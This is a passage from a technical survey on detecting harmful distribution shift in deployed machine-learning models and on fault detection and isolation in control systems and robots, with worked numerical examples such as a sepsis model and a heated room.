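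Rabanser and colleagues suggested checking for harm by having a person label the inputs that the domain classifier rates most typical of the new data, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the pictures. However, these are the most unusual inputs, so accuracy on them may differ from accuracy on the whole stream.

### Shift without harm, and harm without shift

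The size of a shift can be a poor guide to the harm it does, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. A sepsis model has one input, whether the patient has a fever, and predicts sepsis for every patient with a fever.

| | Patients with a fever | Sepsis among them | Sepsis among the rest | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| More fevers | 80% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
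| New virus | 20% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

When the share of patients with a fever rises to 80%, the change in the inputs is large. A likelihood-ratio monitor would typically need only about four patients to reach a ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of a change. But the error rate stays at 10%, because the model is wrong equally often about patients with and without a fever.

The new virus doubles the error rate without changing the distribution of the inputs. (The real pandemic also changed the mix of patients.) No monitor of unlabelled inputs can detect this change, however much data it has, because it raises alarms equally often with and without the virus. Adding the model's predictions or confidence doesn't help, because the model computes them from the same inputs. Detecting such a change requires information about the correct answers.

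### Raising an alarm only for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the risk directly. Before deployment, the operator chooses a tolerance ε and uses a labelled sample to compute U, an upper bound on the original risk. During deployment, the monitor computes L, a lower bound on the current risk, from the cases whose correct answers have come in. It raises an alarm when

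L > U + ε.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, because L cannot exceed U + ε when both bounds are right and the current risk is within the tolerance. So if each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

The lower bound has to be anytime-valid, because the monitor recomputes it as labels arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly checked an ordinary confidence bound on a growing sample. The bound was designed to fail 10% of the time, but the chance that it had failed at least once quickly rose above 10%.

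The method requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, but the distribution may keep changing. If it does, L is a lower bound on the *running risk*, the average risk over all steps since monitoring began.

The two bounds make the monitor conservative. Suppose the sepsis model was wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients before deployment. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives U = 14.3% with a 2.5% chance of error. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, L has to exceed 19.3%. The new virus raises the error rate to 20%, so L would have to be within 0.7 points of the true rate, which would take tens of thousands of labelled patients. Bounds that account for how much the losses vary are tighter. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, such a bound added only about 2.5 points to the original risk for a sample of 1,000. With the same margin here, a few thousand labels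 would be enough.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on pictures that they had blurred, displaced or covered with a zigzag line. With a tolerance of 10 points, only the displacement was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the mildest to a person. They also tested a model that gives a set of possible answers, using pictures of objects with three levels of fog added. Only the thickest fog consistently made the sets miss the right answer more often than the tolerance allowed.

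Podkopaev and Ramdas also compared two slow drifts in simulated data with two classes. The classifier's accuracy stayed acceptable when the share of one class rose from 10% to 45%, but it was much worse when the share rose from 50% to 85%. Conformal martingales behaved similarly in both cases, even though they used a strangeness score based on the correct answers. A martingale's wealth measures evidence of a change and is hard to translate into a loss of accuracy.

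### Late and local failures

A running average can hide a failure that comes late. Suppose a model's error rate is 10%, the limit is 15%, and after T cases the error rate jumps to 30%. After n more cases the running risk is

10% + 20% × n / (T + n),

which reaches 15% when n = T/3. If the jump comes after 3,000 cases, the running risk takes another 1,000 to reach the limit. If it comes after 30,000, it takes another 10,000. The monitor takes longer still, because it also has to gather enough evidence.

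An average over all patients can also hide a failure in a small group. If the error rate rises from 10% to 90% for one patient in twenty, the overall rate rises only to 14%. A monitor with a limit of 15% should then never raise an alarm. Separate monitors for each group would solve this problem, but each would have fewer labels, and their false alarms would add up.

To detect late failures, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any test does. As with an e-detector, this guarantees a minimum average run length but does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shift as a change-point problem, and derives an expected detection delay that is shorter for larger increases in risk.

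*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the risk at each moment instead of its running average. Its monitor is a bettor like those in the previous section, and the bettor's return on each case is the loss minus the limit. Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, this monitor does not need the cases to be independent.

This monitor is still slow to detect late failures. Timans and colleagues calculate that its worst-case delay grows with the time before the change. This happens because their formula bases each bet on the average loss so far and sets the bet to zero while that average is below the limit. In the example with 30,000 good cases, the bettor would therefore stake almost nothing for roughly the next 10,000 cases. Using only recent cases speeds up the response, but they warn that it also makes false alarms more likely.

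In a test on satellite images, real changes in land use over five years made a classifier less reliable. Its error fell slightly at first, then rose steeply. The betting method detected the harm faster than the other methods that control false alarms. Comparing the running average with the limit, without a confidence bound, sometimes raised an alarm before the true risk had passed the limit.

### What assumptions can replace labels

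All these risk monitors need correct answers. An operator who doesn't have those answers has to assume something about how they relate to the inputs.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that the classes become more or less common while the cases within each class look the same. In the sepsis example, 26% of patients have sepsis at baseline. About 69% of patients with sepsis have a fever, compared with 3% of the others. If the share with sepsis doubles to 52%, the share with a fever rises from 20% to 37%. Monitoring the inputs can detect the rise in fevers, and the assumption implies that the model's error rate has risen from 10% to 17%.

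The share with a fever could also rise to 37% under covariate shift. Fever would then mean the same as before, and the error rate would still be 10%. The inputs are identical in the two cases, so the estimate of harm depends entirely on which assumption the operator makes. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that a monitor without labels can detect more than covariate shift, particularly when such assumptions can be made.

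### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's errors. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model may only have to recognise the kinds of case that the first one handles badly. The monitor uses the second model only to flag cases that probably have a large error, so the model does not have to predict the size of each error accurately. The monitor then tracks the share of cases flagged.

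Some flags are wrong, so the monitor takes the share of cases it flags now and subtracts the share it wrongly flagged in labelled data before deployment. Suppose it flagged 12% of the labelled cases, 9% correctly and 3% wrongly. If it now flags 25% of cases, the first model is estimated to be wrong in at least 25 − 3 = 22% of all cases, before subtracting a margin for sampling error.

The calculation assumes that false flags are no more common now than before deployment. If they had risen from 3% to 15% of cases, only 10% of cases would be flagged errors, and the monitor might raise a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic tests, though they do not claim that it always holds exactly.

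Their largest test on natural shifts used US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. Each stream switched to the new data at observation 3,300. The monitor, which flags large errors, detected 48% of the harmful shifts, at observation 3,727 on average, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor, which averaged the predicted errors by putting them straight into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, detected 1%.

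In another set of tests, Amoukou and colleagues left certain kinds of case out of the training data and gradually reintroduced them after deployment. The monitor detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have flagged if it had used the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. These conditions suited the method because the model's errors were concentrated in kinds of case that the second model could learn to recognise.

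### Monitoring a model that adapts

Test-time adaptation makes proxies for error harder to use. Methods such as TENT reduce a model's uncertainty, a natural proxy, whether or not its answers are right. A monitor that flags every prediction with less than 70% confidence may therefore flag fewer as the model gets worse.

Schirmer and colleagues solve this by resetting the threshold after every update. They keep 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment and run each new version of the model on them. They choose the uncertainty threshold that best separates that version's right answers from its wrong ones, and use it to flag predictions on the new, unlabelled data.

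They also weaken the assumption about false flags, which may become more common as long as there are enough unflagged errors to offset the increase. Suppose again that the monitor flags 25% of cases and subtracts the original 3%. If false flags have risen to 6% of cases, only 19% are flagged errors. But if another 4% are unflagged errors, the true error rate is 23%, and the monitor's estimate of at least 22% is still correct.

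To test whether the monitor could detect a collapse, Schirmer and colleagues deliberately caused one. They ran TENT on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the mildest level of added noise. They set the tolerance at 20 percentage points so that the noise alone would not cause an alarm. They then raised the learning rate to 0.1, and after a few updates the model gave every picture the same label. The estimated error rose with the true error, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly after the collapse. With a suitable learning rate, the model kept giving varied labels and the monitor raised no alarm.

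A monitor based on the model's own confidence could catch the collapse because its threshold is chosen using labelled examples. A collapsed model is also wrong about nearly all of these old examples, however confident it is, so the best threshold flags almost everything. Checking accuracy on those examples directly would therefore have caught the collapse too. A harder test of a proxy is whether it can detect a model that still works on the old data and fails only on the new.

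Schirmer and colleagues also tested their monitor under severe noise. For every adaptation method in their main comparison, it raised an alarm after fewer than 800 pictures (25 steps of 32). It correctly raised no alarm on clean pictures or on satellite images, where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. For comparison, they ran Amoukou and colleagues' version with uncertainty in place of the trained error predictor. That version missed the severe shift for three of the five models they compared and raised a false alarm on clean pictures for one.

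The best proxy depends on how the model adapts. For methods that adapt only the network's last layer, uncertainty separated right from wrong answers so poorly that the monitor missed severe shifts. The distance from each picture to the typical example of the nearest class worked better. An operator may not know that a proxy will fail, because checking whether it separates right from wrong answers requires labels from the new data.

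When both groups' assumptions hold, they prevent false alarms but do not ensure that the monitor will detect harm. When the new virus arrives, the sepsis model's inputs and confidence have the same distribution as before, so the share of flagged cases doesn't change. False flags do not become more common, so the assumptions hold, but the monitor raises no alarm even though the error rate has doubled.

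### Adding a few labels

A small number of labels can correct a proxy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the correct answers for many unlabelled cases. They then measure how far these guesses mislead on a few labelled cases. In its simplest form, the estimate is

risk = error according to the guesses, on unlabelled cases + (true error − error according to the guesses), on labelled cases.

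Suppose the guesses give an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, they give 13%, but the true rate is 20%. The guesses are 7 points too low on the labelled cases, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 7 = 19%.

This estimate is right on average, however bad the guesses are. Bad guesses only make it noisier, and the method can use past data to give them less weight. The monitor then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to the corrected estimates, so its limit on false alarms holds regardless of the quality of the guesses.

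Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one test they gradually added noise to pictures, and in another they switched a language model to harder questions at step 200. The table gives the approximate step of each event.

| Test | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels and guesses | Alarm with labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures | 600 | 760 | 800 |
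| Harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

A version of Schirmer and colleagues' monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the picture test. The guesses shortened the delay between the running average passing the limit and the alarm by about 20% for the pictures and 12% for the questions. Detection therefore depended mostly on the labels, even though there were 15 times as many unlabelled cases. In the question test, the running average added another 80 steps of delay, because the risk rose at step 200 but the average did not pass the limit until step 280.

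Better guesses led to earlier alarms in the question test. With a fixed weight on the guesses, the alarm came at step 528 on average when a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, supplied them, and at step 461 when GPT-4.1 did. Adjusting the weight during monitoring reduced these averages to 509 and 450.

This method could detect the new virus that no monitor without labels can detect. A second model trained before the virus would still estimate an error rate of about 10%, but the error rate among the labelled patients would be 20%, and the correction would raise the estimate to match. However, the labelled patients must be a random sample of current patients. If the hospital confirmed the diagnosis only for patients the deployed model had flagged, it would never find the sepsis cases that model had missed, and the correction would be wrong.

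## Fault detection and isolation

The monitors in the previous section can show that a sepsis model's error rate has doubled, but not whether a virus, a new mix of patients or a broken database is responsible. Control engineers have worked on finding the cause of such changes since the 1970s under the name *fault detection and isolation*, where *isolation* means working out which component or relation has changed.

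*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (Venkateswaran and Kravaris, 2025) sorts faults by where they occur. A sensor can drift or freeze, an actuator such as a valve can stick, and a component such as a pipe can leak, which changes the dynamics of the plant itself. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky) divides failure detection into two stages. Engineers first compute a *residual*, the difference between a system model's predictions and the sensor measurements, and then decide what it means.

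### How a fault enters the residual

An *observer* is a copy of the plant's equations that runs on a computer alongside the plant. It receives the same commands as the plant and uses the measurements to correct its estimate. Let x be the plant's state, u the command and y the measurement. A linear plant follows

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with y = Cx,

and the observer computes an estimate x̂ and a residual r from

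dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

r = y − Cx̂.

The designer chooses L, which sets how strongly the measurements correct the estimate. Now suppose that the actuator delivers u + fₐ instead of u, the sensor adds an error fₛ, and the dynamics change from A to A + ΔA. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the estimation error e = x − x̂:

de/dt = (A − LC)e + Bfₐ + ΔA x − Lfₛ

r = Ce + fₛ.

With no faults and a suitable observer gain L, the estimation error e and the residual r both shrink to zero whatever the commands. A sensor fault appears in r immediately, but an actuator fault appears only as its effect builds up in e. A change in the dynamics also reaches r through e, but it is multiplied by the state x, so it has no effect while x is zero.

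In this example, a room's temperature x, in degrees above the outdoor temperature, follows dx/dt = −x + u, with time in hours. A heater running at a fixed power of u = 10 keeps the room 10 degrees warmer than outdoors. The power is fixed because a thermostat would react to a fault and could mask it. With L = 1, the residual responds as follows to three faults.

| Fault | Residual at once | After half an hour | In the end |
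|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads 2 degrees too low | −2.0 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Heater loses a fifth of its power | 0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Open window raises heat loss by a quarter | 0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

An engineer who first looks a day later sees the same residual whichever fault occurred. The thermometer fault is identifiable only at the start, because a room cannot cool by 2 degrees in an instant. Even then, the weak heater and the open window are hard to tell apart. Switching the heater off would help distinguish them, because a weak heater behaves like a healthy one when it is off. An hour later, the residual would be −0.14 if the heater were weak and −0.54 if the window were open.

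The thermometer's residual shrinks from −2 to −1 because the observer's estimate follows the false reading. A larger L makes the observer recover faster from a bad initial estimate, but it also makes the estimate follow a bad sensor more closely. With L = 9, the same fault would leave a residual of only −0.2.

### Parity relations

Engineers can also do without an observer. A *parity relation* is an equation that contains only measurements and commands and that holds as long as there is no fault. If the thermometer takes a reading about every six minutes, the room's equation becomes

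r = y_t − 0.9y_{t−1} − 0.1u_{t−1},

which is zero in normal operation. For larger systems, *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) gives the general recipe. Collect the measurements from a short window in a list y_s and the commands in a list u_s. They satisfy y_s = Ox + Tu_s, where x is the unknown state at the start of the window. Then choose a matrix P for which PO = 0. This removes the unknown state and leaves the residual

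r = P(y_s − Tu_s).

If the thermometer starts reading 2 degrees too low, the room's parity residual is −2 at the first faulty reading and −0.2 from then on. A water tank's level is the running sum of its inflow, so its parity residual is y_t − y_{t−1} − u_{t−1}, and a constant error of −2 in the level sensor gives a residual of −2 once and zero afterward. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (Varga, 2017) calls a fault *strongly detectable* if some residual keeps responding for as long as the fault persists. A constant sensor error in the tank is detectable but not strongly detectable, so a monitor that misses the initial response cannot detect the error later.

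### Which faults engineers can tell apart

Draughts, gusts and changing loads also disturb the residual. An *unknown-input observer* removes the effect of such a disturbance without measuring it. Cristofaro and Johansen (2013), in *Fault-Tolerant Control Allocation*, write it as

dz/dt = Fz + RBu + Ky

x̂ = z + Hy, with R = I − HC.

Suppose a disturbance d enters the plant through a matrix E. With suitable F and K, d affects the estimation error only through the term REd, so the designer looks for an H that makes RE zero.

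For example, suppose two identical rooms each have a heater and a thermometer, and a draught of unknown strength cools both rooms equally. The right H leaves only the difference between the two temperatures, which the draught cannot change. The residual then responds if one heater weakens, but if both weaken by the same amount, the effect looks like a draught and the residual stays at zero.

Varga gives the general condition. Let G_d and G_f describe how the disturbances and the faults affect the measurements, with one column for each. Without noise, fault j is detectable if and only if

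rank [G_d G_fj] > rank G_d,

which means that the disturbances could not have produced the same effect. Engineers can isolate every fault, even when several occur together, if and only if

rank [G_d G_f] = rank G_d + number of faults.

The rank cannot exceed the number of measurements. The two rooms have one draught and two possible heater faults but only two thermometers, so the residual can show that a heater has changed but not which one. An extra assumption can make up for the missing measurement. If heaters can only weaken, and only one at a time, the sign of the difference identifies the faulty heater.

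Many practical schemes are designed for faults that occur one at a time. They use a *bank* of observers, each insensitive to a different set of faults, and record which residuals cross their limits. The pattern of alarms that a fault produces is its *signature*, and engineers can isolate the fault if no other fault has the same signature. Isolating simultaneous faults requires a larger bank. Cristofaro and Johansen study a ship with more thrusters than it needs, in which different thrusters can produce the same overall force. If the ship has six thrusters, and any three have independent effects but no four do, their method needs 20 observers to isolate up to two simultaneous faults.

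### Three thermometers and a model

Suppose a room has three thermometers, A, B and C, and a model predicts the room's temperature from only the heater's commands and the weather. A monitor compares each pair of thermometer readings, and compares the median reading with the model's prediction. It raises an alarm for each difference above 1 degree.

| Situation | A, B, C | Model | Pairs that disagree | Median minus model |
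|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.1, 19.9, 20.0 | 20.0 | none | 0 |
| B reads 4 degrees too low | 20.1, 15.9, 20.0 | 20.0 | A–B, B–C | 0 |
| Window open | 17.1, 16.9, 17.0 | 20.0 | none | −3 |
| All three read 3 degrees too low | 17.1, 16.9, 17.0 | 20.0 | none | −3 |

When B fails, both pairs that include B disagree and the remaining pair agrees. The median is still correct because one bad reading cannot move it far. The room has not changed, so the system should ignore B and keep its model.

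When someone opens the window, the thermometer readings match each other but not the model's prediction. Updating the model may now be the right response, depending on how long the window stays open. However, a weak heater would produce the same pattern. Comparing the thermometers can rule out a fault in one of them, but it can't identify what else has changed. A meter on the heater's power supply would provide another comparison, which would distinguish a weak heater from an open window.

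The last row has the same readings as the one above it. Thermometers that share a power supply or a calibration error can go wrong together, and the pairwise differences then stay at zero. A system that adapted to these readings would learn that the room loses heat faster than it does, and a thermostat would overheat the room by 3 degrees. A sudden drop of 3 degrees in all the readings would be suspicious, because rooms cool gradually, but a slow common drift would not. An instrument that does not share the fault would help, as ground radar did for the X-15-3, but more thermometers of the same kind would not.

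Two faulty thermometers can also make a good one look faulty. If A and B both read 17 while C correctly reads 20, the pairwise differences single out C. The median also differs from the model's prediction, which should make the engineer hesitate, but the readings would be the same if the room had really cooled and C were faulty.

Noise makes the limit difficult to choose. Suppose each reading scatters independently around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, and the monitor checks once a minute. With a limit of 1 degree, the three pairs would produce nearly two false alarms a day. A limit of 1.5 degrees would produce about one every five and a half years, but a thermometer that read 1 degree too low would take 26 minutes on average to push a given pair over the limit, instead of two. A CUSUM of the differences offers a better compromise between false alarms and delay.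 The comparison with the model needs a still wider limit, because a model's errors, unlike noise, may not average out.

### Observers built from neural networks

Many systems have no simple equations from which to build an observer. Cao, Niazi and colleagues (2023), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems*, use a neural network for the difficult part. Their observer feeds the measurements into a larger linear system that is easy to keep stable,

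dẑ/dt = Aẑ + By,

and a trained network converts ẑ into an estimate of the plant's state. The residual for each sensor is the gap between its reading and the reading that this estimate implies.

Cao and colleagues also derive an alarm threshold, which is the sum of the largest possible measurement noise, the network's approximation error and the effect of noise passing through the observer. The derivation requires known limits on the noise. They take the approximation error from the worst case in simulated test data, so the threshold may be too low if the network does worse on other data. The last term of the printed formula omits the network's sensitivity to errors in ẑ, which the derivation requires, so the threshold is safe only if that sensitivity is at most 1.

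Isolation is harder than with the thermometers because the network mixes all the measurements. A fault in one sensor distorts the whole estimate, so the largest residual may belong to a healthy sensor. Cao and colleagues therefore look at how fast each residual changes, since an abrupt fault makes the faulty sensor's residual spike.

In a simulated network of ten oscillators, five of them with sensors, the method isolated a sensor that failed completely and two sensors that developed sudden errors at different times. After a small delay, it also isolated faults that grew gradually as noise or as an oscillation. When an error grew smoothly, the method detected a fault but could not identify the faulty sensor, because the observer followed the false readings and the residuals shrank again.

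### Robots that retrain when their predictions fail

A robot that learns by trial and error may already have a predictor. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a neural network, called a *world model*, to predict what the robot will observe and what reward it will receive. During operation, the robot predicts the next 15 steps and later compares these predictions with what happened. This gives one residual for the observations, averaged over all measured variables, and another for the reward. If either residual moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot starts to retrain both the world model and its behaviour, using only data from after the alarm.

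In a simulated two-legged walker, Domberg and Schildbach halved the gear ratio of a random joint. The walker lost its balance, and the residuals triggered retraining. Within about two minutes of simulated time it was walking again, though it still tripped occasionally. In a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, they cut the speed of three motors in one hind leg to a third. Its gait stabilised after about four minutes on average over nine runs. They show one further run in which the robot never settled and the system eventually stopped adapting.

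The hardware test used a one-tenth-scale model car that had learned to drive in simulation. On the real track its predictions became much worse and it crashed. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes of retraining, and after roughly half an hour it earned about as much reward as in simulation. Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the rear wheels. The car began to spin in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the observation residual hardly changed. The error in predicting how fast the car was turning rose sharply, but averaging it with the errors for the other variables hid the rise. For example, if one of 20 equal errors grows tenfold, their average grows by only 45%.

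Separate residuals for each variable would have caught this change and given a clue to its cause. However, the method does not isolate the cause of an alarm and responds to every alarm with the same retraining. This was reasonable in the experiments, where the robot's body or surroundings had really changed. None of them included a faulty sensor, which could also trigger retraining and teach the world model to predict false readings.

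Domberg and Schildbach report no false-alarm rate. If the residuals were independent and Gaussian, a limit of three standard deviations would give a false alarm every 370 steps on average, or less than 20 seconds at the car's 20 steps per second. Successive residuals overlap, so the real rate could be very different. As with any moving baseline, a slow change can also shift the recent average and so go undetected.

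Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, go further towards isolation. They monitor a robotic crane using only external cameras. One network estimates the crane's hidden properties, such as the strength of each motor, from the last three seconds of movement. A second network predicts the next movement, assuming these properties are still normal. If it received the current estimate instead, it could predict a weak motor's movements well, and much of the evidence of a fault would disappear.

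AWARE was tested on 240 recorded runs of the real crane. Nothing went wrong in 80 runs, something struck the load or its cable in 40, and one of the three motors ran at between 0% and 75% of its normal speed in 120. The estimated properties were better at revealing mild motor faults, and the prediction errors were better at revealing collisions and severe motor faults. Using both gave an average precision of 0.77 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.61 for the best competing method and 0.17 for random guessing. AWARE also identified the weak motor in 88% of cases, or 93% with motion-capture equipment instead of ordinary cameras.

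These figures do not cover faulty sensors either. Beddow and colleagues excluded runs in which something blocked a camera or the load left its view, so the tests do not show whether AWARE can distinguish a faulty camera from a faulty motor.

Isolating a fault also helps determine what a system should do next. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) makes this point about a walking robot that reads gauges. The robot's detector combines a classifier trained on known failures, such as misread gauges, with a world model that flags anything unfamiliar. A response can be planned for a known failure, but an alarm for something unfamiliar does not indicate what to do.

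### Why a model's performance has fallen

For a model that scores patients or customers, isolation means dividing a fall in performance among its possible causes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a formula that separates a changed population from a changed relation. Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old relation between inputs and outcomes, and Z₁(x) its expected loss under the new one. With E₀ and E₁ as averages over the old and new populations, the change in risk is

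(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

The first bracket is the effect of covariate shift, and the last term is the effect of the changed relation. Estimating Z₁ requires outcomes from the new period.

The sepsis model from the previous section had a 10% error rate for patients with and without a fever. Suppose that a virus raises the error rate to 60% for patients with a fever, and that the share of patients with a fever also rises from 20% to 50%. The overall error rate then rises from 10% to 35%. The formula attributes all 25 points to the new relation, because the larger share of fevers would not have changed the error rate under the old one. But the new relation would have added only 10 points if the share of fevers had stayed at 20%. The other 15 points result from the two changes occurring together.

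An average can hide a failure in one group, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* also looks for subgroups whose performance has fallen a lot, and then for the variables whose shift could explain the fall. A domain expert chooses in advance how large a subgroup and a shift must be to matter.

The split between covariate shift and concept shift can also lose its meaning. If a hospital that treated only adults begins to treat children, there is no earlier relation between inputs and outcomes for children to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined when the old and new inputs do not overlap, and proposes a replacement that is well defined in that case.

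Banks face a similar problem when a credit score becomes worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first checks whether a different mix of borrowers explains the fall, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to the model itself. Diagnosis by elimination can go wrong when the list of possible causes is incomplete. This list omits broken data feeds, so the framework could attribute their effects to any of the three causes.

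Leest and colleagues include the data pipeline among the possible sources of a fault. In their earlier example, a music service's failed database join made active customers look inactive. To estimate the harm while the true outcomes are still unknown, they recreate the fault in old data with known outcomes. If, for example, the join now fails for 30% of customers according to the pipeline's logs, the engineer removes the affected features from a random 30% of the old records, fills the gaps as the live pipeline does, and runs the model on the result. To allow for a changed population, the engineer also gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones, judging resemblance only by features the fault did not affect.

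Rerunning the test without the fault shows how much a repair would help. If the model's F1 score is 0.60 with the failed join and 0.70 without it, the repair would raise the score by 0.10.

Leest and colleagues simulated six kinds of pipeline fault in real data sets whose populations also differed. They estimated the F1 score with a method that allows for both the fault and the changed population. With missing data in the music service, its average error was 0.07, compared with 0.10 when allowing only for the changed population and 0.11 when assuming the F1 score had not changed. The combined method was the most accurate in most comparisons, but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming an unchanged F1 score was slightly more accurate.

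The same study also followed the music service's model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults, while the true outcomes arrived 37 days late. In week 6 a join failed for many customers, but repairing it would have gained little, and an incorrect table of payment types mattered more. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score. The size of a fault was therefore a poor guide to which fault to repair first.

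The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall happened even without the simulated faults, as the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. Their method assumes that customers who look the same on the unaffected features still behave as they did, so it cannot reproduce a change in that behaviour. The main experiments also assumed that the engineers had identified every simulated fault correctly. When the researchers withheld information about some of four simultaneous faults, the method's estimates became less accurate.

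### What physical equations supply

The room's equations show where each fault would enter before any fault has happened. Engineers can assess a design without numerical values. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) describes a table with a row for each equation and a column for each variable. Software uses this table to work out which faults can be detected and which can be told apart.

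Good physical models also remain valid in conditions that nobody has recorded. Venkateswaran and Kravaris say engineers often prefer them for diagnosis for this reason, since a large fault can push a plant far from its usual state. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) uses a physical model of the cavities in an X-ray laser because it needs no large training set and still works when the operating point changes. AWARE instead compares the crane with a record of normal runs, and Beddow and colleagues warn that a harmless new operating point may cause false alarms.

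Fault detection with a learned model requires training data that cover normal conditions. It also assumes that the model's predictions become noticeably worse when something is wrong, which may not happen with a flexible network. Setting the alarm limit requires further assumptions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) trained a world model for a two-armed robot only on successful runs, and the model's uncertainty reliably distinguished failures from successes. But the method sets its limit with conformal prediction, which requires exchangeable data, and the paper acknowledges that its data violate this assumption.

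Physical equations do not always predict better than learned models. When Beddow and colleagues used a physics simulator tuned to their crane as the predictor, it reached an average precision of 0.77 with motion-capture data, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for two ordinary world models. Those models had trained on data from the same simulator, with its settings varied and realistic sensor noise added, so part of their success came from the physics. AWARE also learned to identify weak motors in simulation, where each motor's strength could be changed and its true value recorded. Its training covered strengths from 50% to 150% of normal, and its estimates were less accurate for motors below that range.

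A music service's data pipeline has a known structure, and engineers can use a log of failed joins to find which inputs are false and for which customers. No physical law describes why customers leave the service, and no such log records changes in their behaviour. To detect those changes, engineers must wait for the outcomes or ask the customers.

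## Changes that stay hidden until the system is tested

Some changes do not affect any measurement, so waiting for more data does not reveal them. If a robot never uses its left arm, its records will not show that the arm's motor is broken. The fault appears only when the robot has to lift something with that arm or someone tests it.

### The limit of passive monitoring

Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *BAPR*, argue that this limit applies to every monitor. They study robots whose motors can reverse without notice, so that a command of +0.5 acts like −0.5. Suppose two regimes, z and z′, differ only in whether one motor is reversed, and the robot always sends that motor a command of zero. Reversal doesn't change a zero command, so the robot's next observation has the same distribution in both regimes. Its next command depends only on what it has observed, so that has the same distribution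 too. By induction, the whole record follows one distribution, P, in both regimes.

Now let a monitor study the record and name a regime. If both regimes were equally likely at the start, the chance that it names the right one is

½ P(it names z) + ½ P(it names z′) ≤ ½,

because it cannot name both at once. A coin toss does as well. A longer record or a better statistic makes no difference, since the argument holds for any length and any rule. The same reasoning explains why no monitor of unlabelled inputs could detect the new virus in the sepsis example.

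A reversed motor does no harm while its command stays at zero. If the controller doesn't correct for the reversal, the motor's signal is wrong by twice the command, so the harm begins when the robot starts to use the motor. The movement also makes the fault detectable. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang tested a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, with six motors and four known patterns of reversal. Their software compared each command with the movement that followed. It identified the correct pattern in 98.55% of steps but was wrong in almost half of the first eight steps after a switch. It typically first identified the new pattern three steps after the switch.

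### How feedback and adaptation hide faults

A feedback controller hides many faults by keeping measurements close to their targets. In the heated room of the previous section, a fixed power of 10 kept the room 10 degrees warmer than outdoors. Suppose a thermostat now adjusts the power to maintain that difference. If the heater loses a fifth of its output, or an open window raises the heat loss by a quarter, the thermostat raises the commanded power to 12.5. The room stays 10 degrees warmer than outdoors in both cases, so monitoring the temperature alone reveals neither fault. Monitoring the commanded power can reveal that a fault exists, but once the room has settled, it doesn't show which one.

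The compensation also uses up the heater's reserve. Suppose the command cannot exceed 13. On a night one degree colder, the room has to be 11 degrees warmer than outdoors, which now takes a command of 13.75 instead of 11. The room gets too cold, and a fault that may be months old looks like a sudden failure.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes hidden failures in the X-15-3, the rocket plane lost in 1967. Its controller had duplicate channels, and if one failed, the adaptive circuit in the other would raise its gain to compensate. In 65 flights, only two lasting failures affected the system's performance, and the pilot noticed one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight more component failures that had not affected performance in flight. NASA credits the duplicate channels, fail-safe monitors and adaptive gain with limiting the effects of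 failures, but did not determine how much each contributed.

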